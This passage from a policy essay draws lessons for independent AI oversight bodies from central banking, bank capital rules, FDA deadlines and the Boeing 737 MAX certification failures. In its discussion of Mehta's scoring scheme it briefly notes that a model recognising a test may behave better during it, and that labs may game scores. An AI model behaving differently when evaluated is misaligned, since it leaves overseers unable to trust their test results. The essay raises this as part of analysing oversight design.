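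Putting the rule into law makes it harder to abandon, which isn't always an advantage. Argentina wrote its currency's peg to the dollar into law in 1991. The law ended very high inflation, then held through years of recession until the government defaulted on its debts and, in early 2002, abandoned the peg. An AI trigger could have the same weakness. An oversight body can easily enforce it while the only models that cross it are ones few people want, but may struggle to do so when a lab crosses it with a model that hospitals and the army are waiting for.

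### The Taylor rule as a benchmark

In *Discretion versus Policy Rules in Practice* (1993), John Taylor proposed a formula that reacts to the economy instead of ignoring it. The central bank sets its interest rate at

*r* + *p* + ½(*p* − 2) + ½*y*

where *p* is inflation over the past year and *y* is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. *r* is the interest rate, after inflation, that neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down. Taylor set *r* at 2. When inflation rises by one point, the formula raises the interest rate by one and a half, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after inflation. It matched what the Fed had done from 1987 to 1992 quite well. Taylor offered it as a guide for judgement, though in later work Taylor blamed departures from it for bad results.

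Somebody has to supply the inputs, however. The Fed's main interest rate in autumn 2026 was about 3.9 percent. With output at its normal level, the formula can make that look far too low or about right:

| Inflation measure used | Neutral rate *r* | Rate the formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7%, all prices, July 2026 | 2 | 6.6% |
| 3.3%, without food and energy, September 2026 | 2 | 6.0% |
| 3.3%, without food and energy, September 2026 | 1 | 5.0% |
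| 2.5%, an invented forecast for the coming year | 1 | 3.8% |

The economist Robin Brooks did this exercise with the Fed's own forecasts in *Is the Fed Behind the Curve?* (2026) and concluded that the Fed wasn't far behind. Someone else could honestly use the same rule and conclude that it was two points behind. A rule doesn't protect against mistakes in its inputs, as Athanasios Orphanides showed by feeding the formula the figures that officials had at the time instead of later, revised ones. In the 1970s officials badly overestimated how much the American economy could produce, so the formula would have recommended rates not far from the ones that let inflation take off.

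Robert Hetzel, who worked at the Richmond Fed for decades, replies to that in *Reforming the Federal Reserve* (2026). He prefers a version of the rule that responds to changes in how fully the economy is using its resources, so nobody has to estimate the right level. His main argument for a rule is that it helps a central bank learn. A bank that explains each decision by the latest forecast can blame every bad result on some outside event, whereas a bank with a published rule has to debate whether the rule was at fault.

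### Inflation targets as constrained discretion

Britain replaced its failed peg with an inflation target in October 1992, following New Zealand and Canada. Ben Bernanke and Frederic Mishkin argued in *Inflation Targeting* (1997) that the new approach was a framework rather than a rule, because it fixes only the goal. The bank has to publish its reasoning, and in some countries its governor must write a public letter if inflation misses the target. This is the constrained discretion that Bernanke later recommended for the Fed.

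An article from AIER, a free-market research institute, calls constrained discretion a more pleasant name for discretion. Central bankers still decide when to stop acting as if they had a rule, and they are most likely to stop in a crisis. Financiers know this and take bigger risks because they expect a rescue. This time-inconsistency problem is real, but the article overlooks that the constraint applies to a result the public can look up, and that a bank that keeps missing its target has to keep explaining why.

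It is less clear whether the targets themselves lowered inflation. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared twenty rich countries in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2004). Inflation fell further in the countries that adopted targets, but it had also started higher there. Once Ball and Sheridan adjusted for the starting level, the difference disappeared.

### Two readings of the 2021 to 2023 inflation

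American consumer prices rose 9.1 percent in the year to June 2022, and the Fed had kept its interest rate near zero until March of that year. People who favour rules see this as a clear failure of discretion. Taylor's original formula, applied to late 2021 inflation excluding food and energy, gives a rate of about 8 percent. Hetzel also blames policy. In Hetzel's account, the pandemic had reduced what the economy could produce, but the Fed responded to unemployment with a huge stimulus because it assumed that high unemployment would hold prices down.

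The other reading is that nobody writing a rule would have foreseen a pandemic followed by a war. Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard estimated in *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023) that energy, food and shortages of particular goods explained most of the early rise, while the overheated job market contributed little at first and more later. Inflation also went above 10 percent in Britain and the euro area, whose central banks set their own policy. This is good evidence about what caused the inflation, but a weaker defence of the Federal Reserve's decision to wait until March 2022 to raise interest rates, since inflation had been high for most of a year by then.

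For *An Early Retrospective on Monetary Policy in the Powell Era* (2026), Christina and David Romer read the record of the Fed's meetings under Jerome Powell in chronological order. They call the period when the Fed saw inflation and didn't act "Inflation Forbearance". According to the economist Marcus Nunes in *Grading Powell with the Wrong Ruler*, they admire Powell but still judge that forbearance unreasonable.

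Part of the delay, though, came from a commitment that looked like a rule. In September 2020 the Fed said it would keep its rate near zero until employment had fully recovered and inflation had reached 2 percent and was on course to go somewhat higher. Officials wrote this *forward guidance*, or advance notice of future decisions, after a decade in which inflation had been too low. By spring 2021 inflation had passed 2 percent, but employment hadn't recovered. The Romers conclude that such guidance "can be a barrier to reacting quickly to changed conditions". The episode therefore doesn't wholly support either fixed rules or discretion, because the Fed used its judgement badly, including when it decided what to promise.

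### The Federal Reserve in late 2026

Kevin Warsh, chosen by a president who wanted lower rates, replaced Powell as Fed chair on 22 May 2026. In late July the Fed held its rate and Warsh explained little. Investors responded by pushing up long-term interest rates, and by mid-September the government was paying 5 percent to borrow for ten years, according to the Associated Press story *Warsh likely to side with financial markets over Trump* (Rugaber, 2026). Economists quoted in the story thought another hold would look like giving in to the White House.

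Warsh, the new Fed chair, called 2 percent inflation "a firm, fixed target" in an August speech, *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026). Hetzel quotes an earlier piece in which Warsh had doubted that it was wise to tie the Fed to one precise inflation target, so this was a firmer commitment than people had reason to expect. In the speech, Warsh rejected a mechanical Taylor rule because knowledge of the economy "just doesn't extend that far", but promised to work on "more robust rules". Warsh also wanted much less forward guidance, partly because of what happened in 2021.

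The Fed raised its rate on 16 September for the first time in three years, and Warsh's tough remarks afterwards helped send the Dow Jones share index down 1.2 percent (CBS News, *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation*, 2026). In October it held rates, though two policymakers pushed for another rise, including Lisa Cook, whom the president had tried to remove the year before (Central Banking, *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings*, 2026). Warsh acknowledged that inflation had by then been above target for close to six years (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). In 2027 the Fed will devote one of its eight meetings to strategy, with no vote on rates, and Warsh expects two such meetings in 2028.

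Brooks thinks nothing in the data justified so sharp a change between July and September, and that the Fed now follows a narrative instead of a framework. In Brooks's view, Warsh tried one story and found another when the markets rejected it. Bill Dudley, a former head of the New York Fed, had warned in *Warsh has deeper problems than a rocky start at the Fed* (2026) that dropping forward guidance was fine but leaving policy to the markets was not. Warsh described a version of this danger in August, saying that if investors take their view from the Fed and the Fed takes its view from investors, both are looking in a mirror and may miss something new. The same could happen in AI oversight if a lab tests only for what it thinks the overseer cares about and the overseer uses the lab's results to decide what to worry about.

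The president's pressure continued in public. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's direct calls with Fed Chair Warsh revive independence concerns* describes reports of repeated calls to Warsh. On 3 December, President Trump said that Warsh had phoned that morning to praise the economy, then joked that the bad part would be a rate rise. Investors already expected one the following week, according to ABC News' *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth* (2026). Drechsel's method wouldn't count the call alone as pressure, and so far the Fed has raised rates, against the president's wishes. Trump has blamed the September rise on the twelve-member committee but not on its chair. This gives some support to the kind of board that Waller modelled in the 1980s and 1990s, whose long, overlapping terms prevent any single election or appointment from reversing its policy.

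### What carries over to AI oversight

Most rich countries have settled on constrained discretion for monetary policy, and none has gone back to targeting the money supply, even after the inflation surge that began in 2021. This is a strong precedent for giving an AI overseer's experts similar freedom, but it depends on several features of monetary policy, most of which AI oversight lacks.

A central bank has one published target, and in the United States neither the Fed nor the banks it supervises compile the figure that shows whether the target was met. An AI overseer is supposed to keep risk acceptable across harms as different as a stolen password file and an epidemic, and the labs supply much of the evidence. If its charter only requires it to "keep risk low", nobody can show that it has failed, so it has full discretion in practice and AIER's complaint about a pleasant name would be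 fair. Choosing a measurable stand-in, such as a test score, brings back the problem of Goodhart's law. An overseer can instead publish, and be held to, measures of its own conduct, such as how often its board shortened a hold that its testers had recommended.

Central banks also get frequent feedback. Changes in interest rates take a year or more to work, but a new inflation figure comes out every month. Serious AI accidents may be too rare for an oversight body to learn much from them. Suppose a strict overseer leaves a 2 percent chance of a disaster each year and a lax one leaves 4 percent. The strict overseer gets through ten years without a disaster 82 percent of the time, and the lax one 66 percent. After ten years without a disaster, someone who initially thought the two kinds equally likely would be only 55 percent sure that the overseer was strict. Near misses and incident reports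 would add information, if labs disclose them.

This weakens the case for rules as well as the case for discretion. Central banks could see that money targets had stopped working because they could measure both money growth and inflation. An AI overseer might keep applying a ten-task trigger for years after it had stopped tracking danger. That could also happen sooner than it did with money targets, since new AI models arrive every few months, while banking took a decade or so to change. The failures of monetary rules are therefore, if anything, a better guide to AI oversight than the successes of monetary discretion.

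Errors in monetary policy are usually reversible. The Fed can undo a rate rise at its next meeting. The inflation of 2021 did lasting damage to many households, but policymakers could still respond to it. An AI overseer can likewise lift a needless hold, but it can't undo the release of an open-weight model. The record of central banks therefore supports wide discretion over the length of ordinary holds much more than over open-weight releases.

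Another difference is the instrument. The Fed sets short-term interest rates without asking anyone's permission and has decades of estimates of what they do. The British and American AI overseers need a lab's agreement to get a model to test, and nobody has a good estimate of how much risk a sixty-day hold removes. The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 what such uncertainty implies under a squared loss. If the effect of one unit of action has mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, the best response is

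1 / (1 + *σ*²/*m*²)

of what it would be if the effect were certain. With *σ* as large as *m*, the policymaker should do half as much. Central bankers often cite this as a reason to move slowly. An AI overseer shouldn't borrow that habit without thought, because the result assumes that doing too little is no worse than doing too much.

Finally, central banks can quickly see in financial markets when people stop believing them. The Turkish lira fell by as much as 15 percent on the first trading day after Erdoğan dismissed the governor in March 2021. Long-term American rates rose within weeks of Warsh's unexplained hold. *Building the bridge between authorities*, a column from the central banking think tank OMFIF, argues that automated trading now prices a loss of credibility within minutes. The signal isn't perfect. *Political pressure and markets reaction*, which measures pressure on the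 Fed from four decades of Reuters articles, notes that investors barely reacted to some presidential comments in 2019. But lenders have a reason to watch a central bank, because they lose money when it gives in.

An AI lab's investors have nearly the opposite interest. If an overseer gives in and allows a launch, the lab's shares will probably rise, just as they would if the model were safe. Insurers who cover AI accidents might one day provide a better signal, though their premiums would barely reflect the risk of a catastrophe too large to insure. Until then, an overseer has to pay for information that central banks get free, perhaps by hiring outsiders to re-examine a sample of its closed cases. Without such a check, the success of independent central banks is weak evidence that an independent AI overseer would use its freedom well.

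## Learning from bank, drug and aircraft supervisors

An AI overseer's work is closer to that of officials who examine banks, approve drugs or certify aircraft than to that of a central bank, which sets one interest rate for a whole economy. These officials judge one firm or product at a time, and the firm usually knows more than they do and loses money if they say no. They have also failed often and publicly enough for researchers to work out some of the reasons.

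### Savings and loans that stayed open

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money to homebuyers for thirty years at fixed rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and at market prices much of the industry was insolvent. The government insured the deposits, but its insurance fund couldn't afford to close so many thrifts, so regulators let them stay open. This is *forbearance*, a supervisor's choice not to act on a breach it knows about. The regulators also lowered the minimum capital from 5 percent to 3 percent and approved accounting methods that concealed losses. (*Capital* is the owners' stake in a bank, which absorbs losses before anyone else has to.)

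Suppose a thrift owes its depositors 100 and has assets worth 95. Closing it today costs the insurance fund 5. If it stays open, the owners can make a bet that gains 10 or loses 20 with equal probability. If the bet succeeds, the assets are worth 105 and the owners keep 5. If it fails, the assets are worth 75 and the fund pays 25. The bet loses money on average, but the owners like it because they have nothing left to lose. Waiting raises the fund's expected cost from 5 to 12.5, but it also gives the supervisor an even chance of never having to report a failure.

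Many thrifts made bets like this on property development. Politicians helped some of them delay action by regulators. In 1987 five senators met regulators about Lincoln Savings, whose owner, Charles Keating, had raised about $1.3 million for their campaigns and causes. The examiners in San Francisco recommended seizing Lincoln, but their superiors in Washington took the case away from them. Lincoln failed two years later and cost taxpayers more than $2 billion. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, later put the cost of the whole crisis at about $153 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1991 that delay had roughly doubled the cost.

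### Capital triggers that fired late

Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, a ladder of consequences that start automatically as a bank's capital falls. In simplified form, leaving out a second set of limits that adjusts for risk, the original ladder was:

| Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | Nothing |
| 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
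| 3% to 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital within 45 days, and its growth is limited |
| 2% to 3% | The supervisor must also impose stronger measures, such as making the bank raise capital or sell itself |
| 2% or less | The supervisor must close the bank within 90 days, unless it and the FDIC agree on a better course and document why |

The ladder still leaves supervisors some judgement, but they have to record it in writing and get a second agency's consent. It also avoids making the outcome depend on a single finding, as the automatic three-month hold did, which gave a lab reason to bribe a tester.

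Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found that banks raised their capital ratios once the law was in place, without taking offsetting risks. But Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found that in New England's banking crisis of around 1990, examiners had usually identified and restricted troubled banks before their capital fell far enough to set off the new triggers. Evidence from the next crisis supported this finding. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2011 that every bank that had gone through the process for low capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money, and that these losses were about as large, relative to the banks' size, as those at banks that failed without going through it.

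The triggers fire late because they depend on reported capital, which falls only when a bank reports a loss. Seru (2025), in *Too Many Rules and Too Much Discretion?*, gives a recent example. As interest rates rose in 2022 and early 2023, American banks built up about $2 trillion in losses that they didn't yet have to report, roughly equal to their total capital. More than 60 percent of the losses were on securities that trade easily, so anyone could have looked up the prices. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised in the week it failed. There is an argument for ignoring such losses if a bank can hold its bonds until they mature and pay in full, but it may have to sell them sooner when depositors withdraw their money.

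The ten-task trigger for AI models could lag in a similar way, because it depends on the last version tested. If a model in training learns to complete another task every ten days and the overseer tests it once a quarter, a model that completed nine tasks in March may complete eighteen by June. An AI overseer with access can at least run the test itself, whereas capital triggers rely heavily on the bank's own accounts. The overseer would have more trouble with the final step, withdrawing the model. The FDIC can sell a failed bank over a weekend and insured depositors still have their money on Monday, but nobody has a comparable procedure for a model that thousands of businesses use.

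### The same bank under two examiners

Many American banks have two supervisors, a state banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining the healthier banks every twelve or eighteen months to reduce paperwork. The schedule is set in advance, so whether a bank is in trouble doesn't determine which supervisor examines it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how both supervisors rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

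Federal and state examiners apply the same rules and rate banks from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst, but federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 percent. State examiners then partly reversed the federal downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The two disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management, the part of the rating that leaves most to judgement. According to Seru, later research found that this part accounts for about half of the variation in the overall rating.

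Banks responded to the tougher examiners by reporting more bad loans and holding more capital. They also made less profit, but their lending did not grow more slowly. Some of the changes began two quarters before the federal team arrived. States where the gap between the examiners was larger had more bank failures. Banks were 40 percent more likely to end up in severe distress if their past federal ratings had been harsher than their state ratings by one standard deviation more than usual. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these findings don't prove state examiners' leniency caused the distress, but the findings make it harder to argue that federal examiners were simply too strict.

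The study found no sign that state examiners were seeking jobs at banks. High local unemployment explained more of the leniency than any other factor, and departments short of money and staff were also more lenient. An examiner who worries about jobs in the state can be too lenient without any bribe or job offer. A government whose country has one big AI lab might have similar worries, and so might its oversight body, even if the body's staff were strictly banned from moving to the industry.

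State supervisors disputed the study, and the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (2012) sent the researchers written comments on an early version. William Haraf, then California's banking commissioner, pointed out that two of the four authors worked in the Federal Reserve system and said "There is a bias there", according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* His objection has some force because bank ratings are confidential, so few outsiders can check the data. But it doesn't explain why examiners from the FDIC, a separate agency, also made 60 percent of the downgrades at the banks they shared with the states.

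Taking turns may itself have weakened supervision. Before the rotation, both supervisors examined these banks in the same year. After they began alternating, the banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar national banks without rotation. If two AI overseers share the testing of a lab, they would do better to test the same model at the same time than to take alternate releases.

An AI overseer couldn't repeat this study on its own decisions. It would need about 130 downgrades to have a good chance of telling a 62–38 split from an even one. Even if every model were downgraded, five labs each releasing three major models a year would take almost nine years to produce that many. But an AI overseer can give two teams identical copies of a model on the same day and compare their reports, which a bank examiner can't do with a bank.

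### Simple and complex rules for bank capital

Banks must hold capital in proportion to their assets, and regulators measure that proportion in two main ways. A *leverage ratio* divides capital by total assets. A *risk-weighted* ratio first multiplies each asset by a weight for its risk, so that a government bond might count for nothing and a business loan in full. A bank with assets of 1,000 and capital of 30 has a leverage ratio of 3 percent. If its assets have an average weight of 30 percent, they count as 300 and its risk-weighted ratio is 10 percent.

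Either number can mislead. If the bank calculates the weights with its own model and revises that model so that the average weight falls to 25 percent, its risk-weighted ratio rises to 12 percent although nothing else about the bank has changed. If the bank instead sells 200 of government bonds and makes 200 of business loans, it becomes much riskier, but its leverage ratio stays at 3 percent. The risk-weighted ratio does reflect that change, falling to 6 percent.

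The international rules for weighting banks' risks grew from 30 pages in the first Basel agreement, in 1988, to 616 in the third, in 2010. The first had five weights, but by the third a large bank might have to estimate thousands of numbers for its loans alone. *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech by Haldane and Madouros (2012), checked whether the extra detail had helped. It compared about 100 banks with over $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006, of which 37 later failed or needed a government rescue. Risk-weighted capital ratios before the crisis didn't differ significantly between the failures and the survivors. The leverage ratios of the failures were lower by 1.2 percentage points on average, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

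They gave a statistical reason for expecting this. A complicated formula has many weights to estimate, and when there are few past failures to estimate them from, the weights partly reflect coincidences. In one experiment they predicted American bank failures with a formula that combined five indicators. When the formula was based on data from only 100 banks, it was less accurate than any single indicator. It was also less accurate than simply assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks it was more accurate than that assumption but still less accurate than a single measure of liquidity.

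The same speech also contains evidence for the other side. Among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure but the leverage ratio didn't. One explanation is that risks at small banks are easier to calculate. Another is that American banks already faced a leverage limit, and some had met it by choosing riskier assets, as Goodhart's law would predict. Large banks also argue that a leverage limit encourages riskier assets. American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, an opinion piece, relies on an industry group's test of how poorly the ratio measures risk. Grill and Lang, economists at the European Central Bank, concluded that a leverage limit leads some banks to take slightly more risk, but that the extra capital outweighs this added risk. Aikman and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, also found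 that simple indicators often predicted the failure of large banks better than complex indicators did.

There is direct evidence that banks understate their own risks. Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared American banks that had lent to the same borrower and found that those with less capital reported lower risk. The Bank of England's *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* (2013) describes the long-run result as a drift towards self-regulation. If a rule's inputs come from the firm, the firm has discretion, even under a 600-page rulebook. An AI rule that depends on a lab's own estimate of how likely its model is to cause harm would give the lab the same discretion.

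Haldane and Madouros proposed a shorter rulebook and far fewer, much more experienced supervisors, so that simple rules would not replace judgement. They also wanted leverage and risk-weighted limits given equal standing, so that each would cover the other's weakness. That advice seems suited to AI, where evidence is scarce and conditions change fast. But they could compare the two ratios only because 37 large banks had failed. There is no list of failed frontier models for comparing a count of completed hacking tasks with a more elaborate score. A leverage ratio also has a known link to failure, because a bank whose losses exceed its capital is insolvent by definition, whereas completing ten hacking tasks is only a sign of danger.

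### An indicator that supervisors can overrule

The third Basel agreement also created the *countercyclical capital buffer*, extra capital that banks build up during a lending boom and may use in a slump. National authorities decide how large it should be, but they have to start from a published indicator called the credit gap. This is how far private debt, as a percentage of national income, stands above its long-run trend. The guide sets the buffer at zero for a gap of up to 2 points and at 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets for a gap of 10 or more. In between it rises in a straight line:

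buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8.

A gap of 6 points suggests a buffer of 1.25 percent. The authority may choose another number as long as it explains itself.

Authorities have used that freedom a great deal. British debt had grown so fast before 2008 that its trend kept rising for years afterwards, leaving the gap far below zero. Under the guide, the buffer would therefore have been zero, but the Bank of England began raising it in 2017. When the pandemic arrived in March 2020, the Bank cut the buffer back to zero, which let banks use capital that a mechanical rule would not have made them build up. The Federal Reserve had the same freedom and left its buffer at zero in the years before the pandemic. Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina had warned in 2011 that the gap often stays high after a boom has ended, so following it mechanically could tighten policy in a recession.

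An AI overseer could likewise publish, for each failed model, both the hold its formula suggests and the hold it chose. The British case shows that experts can have good reasons to depart from a formula, and publishing both would at least let outsiders see how often they depart from it. However, explaining a departure restrains an authority only if somebody reads the explanation and can challenge the authority over it. Many investors and economists scrutinize bank capital decisions for a living, but AI holds so far have a much smaller audience.

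### Drugs approved just before the deadline

A rule can also leave the decision to experts and set only the deadline. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which promised in return to finish 90 percent of its reviews by a deadline. That deadline is now six months for urgent drugs and ten for most others, and the agency puts the fees at risk if it misses its targets.

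Drug reviewers sped up as the deadline approached. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) estimated in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* the chance that an urgent drug still under review would be approved in a given month. Under the six-month limit, that chance was eight times higher in month six than in month four, and by month eight it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, there was no such surge in month six.

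Researchers and the FDA disagree about whether the rush did harm. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before the deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given the agency's strongest warning label, against 3 percent of other drugs. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the figures, and one of its officials argued that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then admitted that he had missed four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records had errors too. The corrected figures were 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved shortly before the deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made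 Soon Before Deadlines*.

The correction cut the ratio from nearly five to three, and the gap now amounts to about nine extra problem drugs in thirteen years. In the 2012 paper, which followed 337 drugs, approval just before the deadline multiplied the odds of a new strongest-level warning by 3.27 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.92. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still had clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they fixed both, they found that the link was no longer robust or statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both sides came to the question with prior commitments. With so few problem drugs, reclassifying a handful of cases can change the answer. It is therefore only plausible that the well-established surge in approvals before the deadline causes harm.

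Deadlines also got useful drugs to patients sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the fee programme had saved at least 140,000 years of life and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. So even if Carpenter is right about safety, the deadlines may have been worth having.

Short deadlines are more worrying for AI reviews than for drug reviews. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can miss the deadline, and the drug stays off the market in the meantime. Janet Woodcock, then the agency's drug chief, said it could also refuse approval if it had doubts about safety (CTV News, *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*). When a voluntary thirty-day AI review runs out, the lab may launch anyway. Drug companies also finish their main trials before the clock starts. AI testers often have to produce the evidence while it is running, so a short deadline leaves them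 with less evidence as well as less time to assess it.

### Boeing's engineers as inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft best, and flying got safer for decades under this system.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far it could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but a safety assessment that Boeing gave the FAA still used the smaller figure. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

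A congressional investigation in 2020 found that independent checks on the Boeing 737 MAX had been missing or weak in several places. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal accidents over its lifetime. Despite this estimate, the agency chose forbearance and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them only after the second crash, when most other countries already had. Congress has since required the FAA to approve each employee who does certification work on its behalf, and to review a manufacturer's safety-critical assumptions before delegating that work.

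AI overseers depend on labs' engineers for the same reason, and a lab can also change a model after the assessment. The overseer can guard against this with fairly little effort by recording the exact version it tested and treating any later change in the model's tools or permissions as a reason to reassess it. But delegated checking in aviation relies on detailed engineering standards, flight recorders and independent crash investigators, most of which AI lacks. If delegation failed under those conditions, an AI overseer has more reason than an aviation regulator to run the most important tests itself.

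### Mehta's buffers for frontier AI

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes to adapt bank buffers to the models that labs use internally. A riskier deployment would have to meet stricter conditions, such as isolation from the network or more independent testing. Three scores determine how strict. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

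ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing power used to train the model. *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems. Both range from 0 to 1, with 1 set by the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. The second score adds up the hours experts have spent attacking the model, giving less weight to hours from testers who work for the lab or have limited access. The third runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

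In Mehta's worked example, a lab uses Model X, which took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, as a research assistant. The lab has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the overseer estimates its autonomy at between 0.55 and 0.85 and its reach at between 0.10 and 0.25. The overseer multiplies the training operations by the top of each range and gets about 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model in the strictest tier, starting at 5 × 10²⁵. The middle estimates of 0.70 and 0.15 would have put it below that tier. A lab that hides more gets wider ranges and therefore stricter treatment. An overseer could adopt that idea without the rest of the scheme.

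Someone has to judge the inputs to the formula, even though it looks like a rule. For the same model, the low ends of the two ranges would give a score of about 1.7 × 10²⁵, just over a quarter of the score from the high ends. A lab could move Model X out of the strictest tier by persuading the overseer to lower the top estimate of reach from 0.25 to 0.19, and lobbying for that change would attract much less attention than lobbying to lift a hold.

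The testing score has the same difficulty:

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours. The weights prevent the lab from passing on its 1,200 internal hours alone, but it could still pass by adding 1,374 hours from its own team, about a month's work for eight people, with no extra outside hours. An overseer could close that gap by setting a separate minimum for independent hours. The access weights work better, since giving the government institute full access makes each of the institute's hours count two and a half times as much.

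Model X scores 0.62 for consistency, below the required 0.75, but the result depends on who chooses the tests and how they weigh a refusal against a misused tool. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it. No formula combines the three scores, and in the example all three support the same decision, so it doesn't show how to treat a model that is dangerous but well tested, or harmless but erratic. Mehta presents all the weights and thresholds as illustrations for a pilot to calibrate, which is fair for a first proposal, but those choices make up most of the policy.

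Measuring autonomy and reach against the industry's leader causes a further problem. If a rival releases an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, Model X's autonomy score halves although Model X hasn't changed. Mehta also wants buffers to tighten when the whole industry speeds up, using an index that serves the same purpose as the credit gap and is based mainly on changes in ECAR. But if every lab's agents become twice as autonomous together, their autonomy scores stay the same, and ECAR reflects only the growth in computing power. The increase in autonomy could then affect the index only through its two other inputs, dangerous-capability tests and the trend in benchmark scores.

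Mehta expects that labs would game the scores, as banks gamed risk weights, and borrows the remedies from bank regulation. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives. The AI version would have published tables for assigning autonomy and reach, and labs would disclose their own score beside the standard one. Mehta also concedes that AI has no balance sheet to audit and no creditors who keep repricing a lab's risk, and that the scheme could give false assurance by "importing the appearance of rigour". That worry seems justified, given what Haldane and Madouros found with data on only 100 banks, because there are no failures on which to base an AI formula.

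Before anyone attaches consequences to the tables, a pilot could give two teams the same file on a model and check whether they put the model in the same tier. State and federal bank examiners still disagreed in a consistent direction, despite common rules and decades of practice.

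## Deciding how far the overseer can be insulated

Even without bribes, state bank examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high or their own department was short of money. A founding law that called them "independent" would have changed neither condition. Independence consists of several separate protections, and a designer can make each one weak or strong.

### Seven protections

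| Protection | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A minister picks the head alone | Staggered terms, with the legislature confirming each member |
| Removal | At will | Only for misconduct, which a court can review |
| Budget | The ministry decides each year | A levy on labs, fixed for five years |
| Mandate | "Promote safe AI and national competitiveness" | One goal, with ministers responsible for the rest |
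| Access to models | Each lab agrees release by release | A legal right that covers unreleased models |
| Publication | After the ministry or the lab approves the text | A duty to publish by a set date, with a short list of permitted redactions |
| Later jobs | Staff may join a lab the next day | A two-year wait on partial pay |

A weak protection can undermine a strong one. Congress gave the seven governors of the Federal Reserve fourteen-year terms, one of which ends every two years. A president normally fills two seats in a four-year term and needs most of eight years to appoint a majority. If the president could dismiss governors at will, he or she could open all seven seats on the first day, despite the long terms.

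The American testing centre shows how much a government can change an overseer without a new law. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, described a plan for three of its senior officials to report to the president's science policy director and the national cyber director. Critics told the AP they feared the White House would mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought working closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

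A private evaluator can have more money than a government one. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, seven times CAISSI's annual budget, though the money may have to last several years. But private evaluators still depend on labs for access to models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting multi-year funding and model access in the same agreement, so that a lab can't quietly withdraw either.

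A designer can ask, for each protection in the table, who could weaken it within a month without a vote in the legislature. The Commerce Department, the White House or a lab could weaken nearly all of CAISI's protections in that way.

### What unelected officials may decide

Strong protection isn't always desirable, because it also protects officials from voters. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may hand power to officials whom politicians can't direct. Slightly condensed, the tests are:

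1. The legislature can state a goal clearly enough for everyone to see whether the officials met it.
2. Society's preferences on the matter are reasonably settled.
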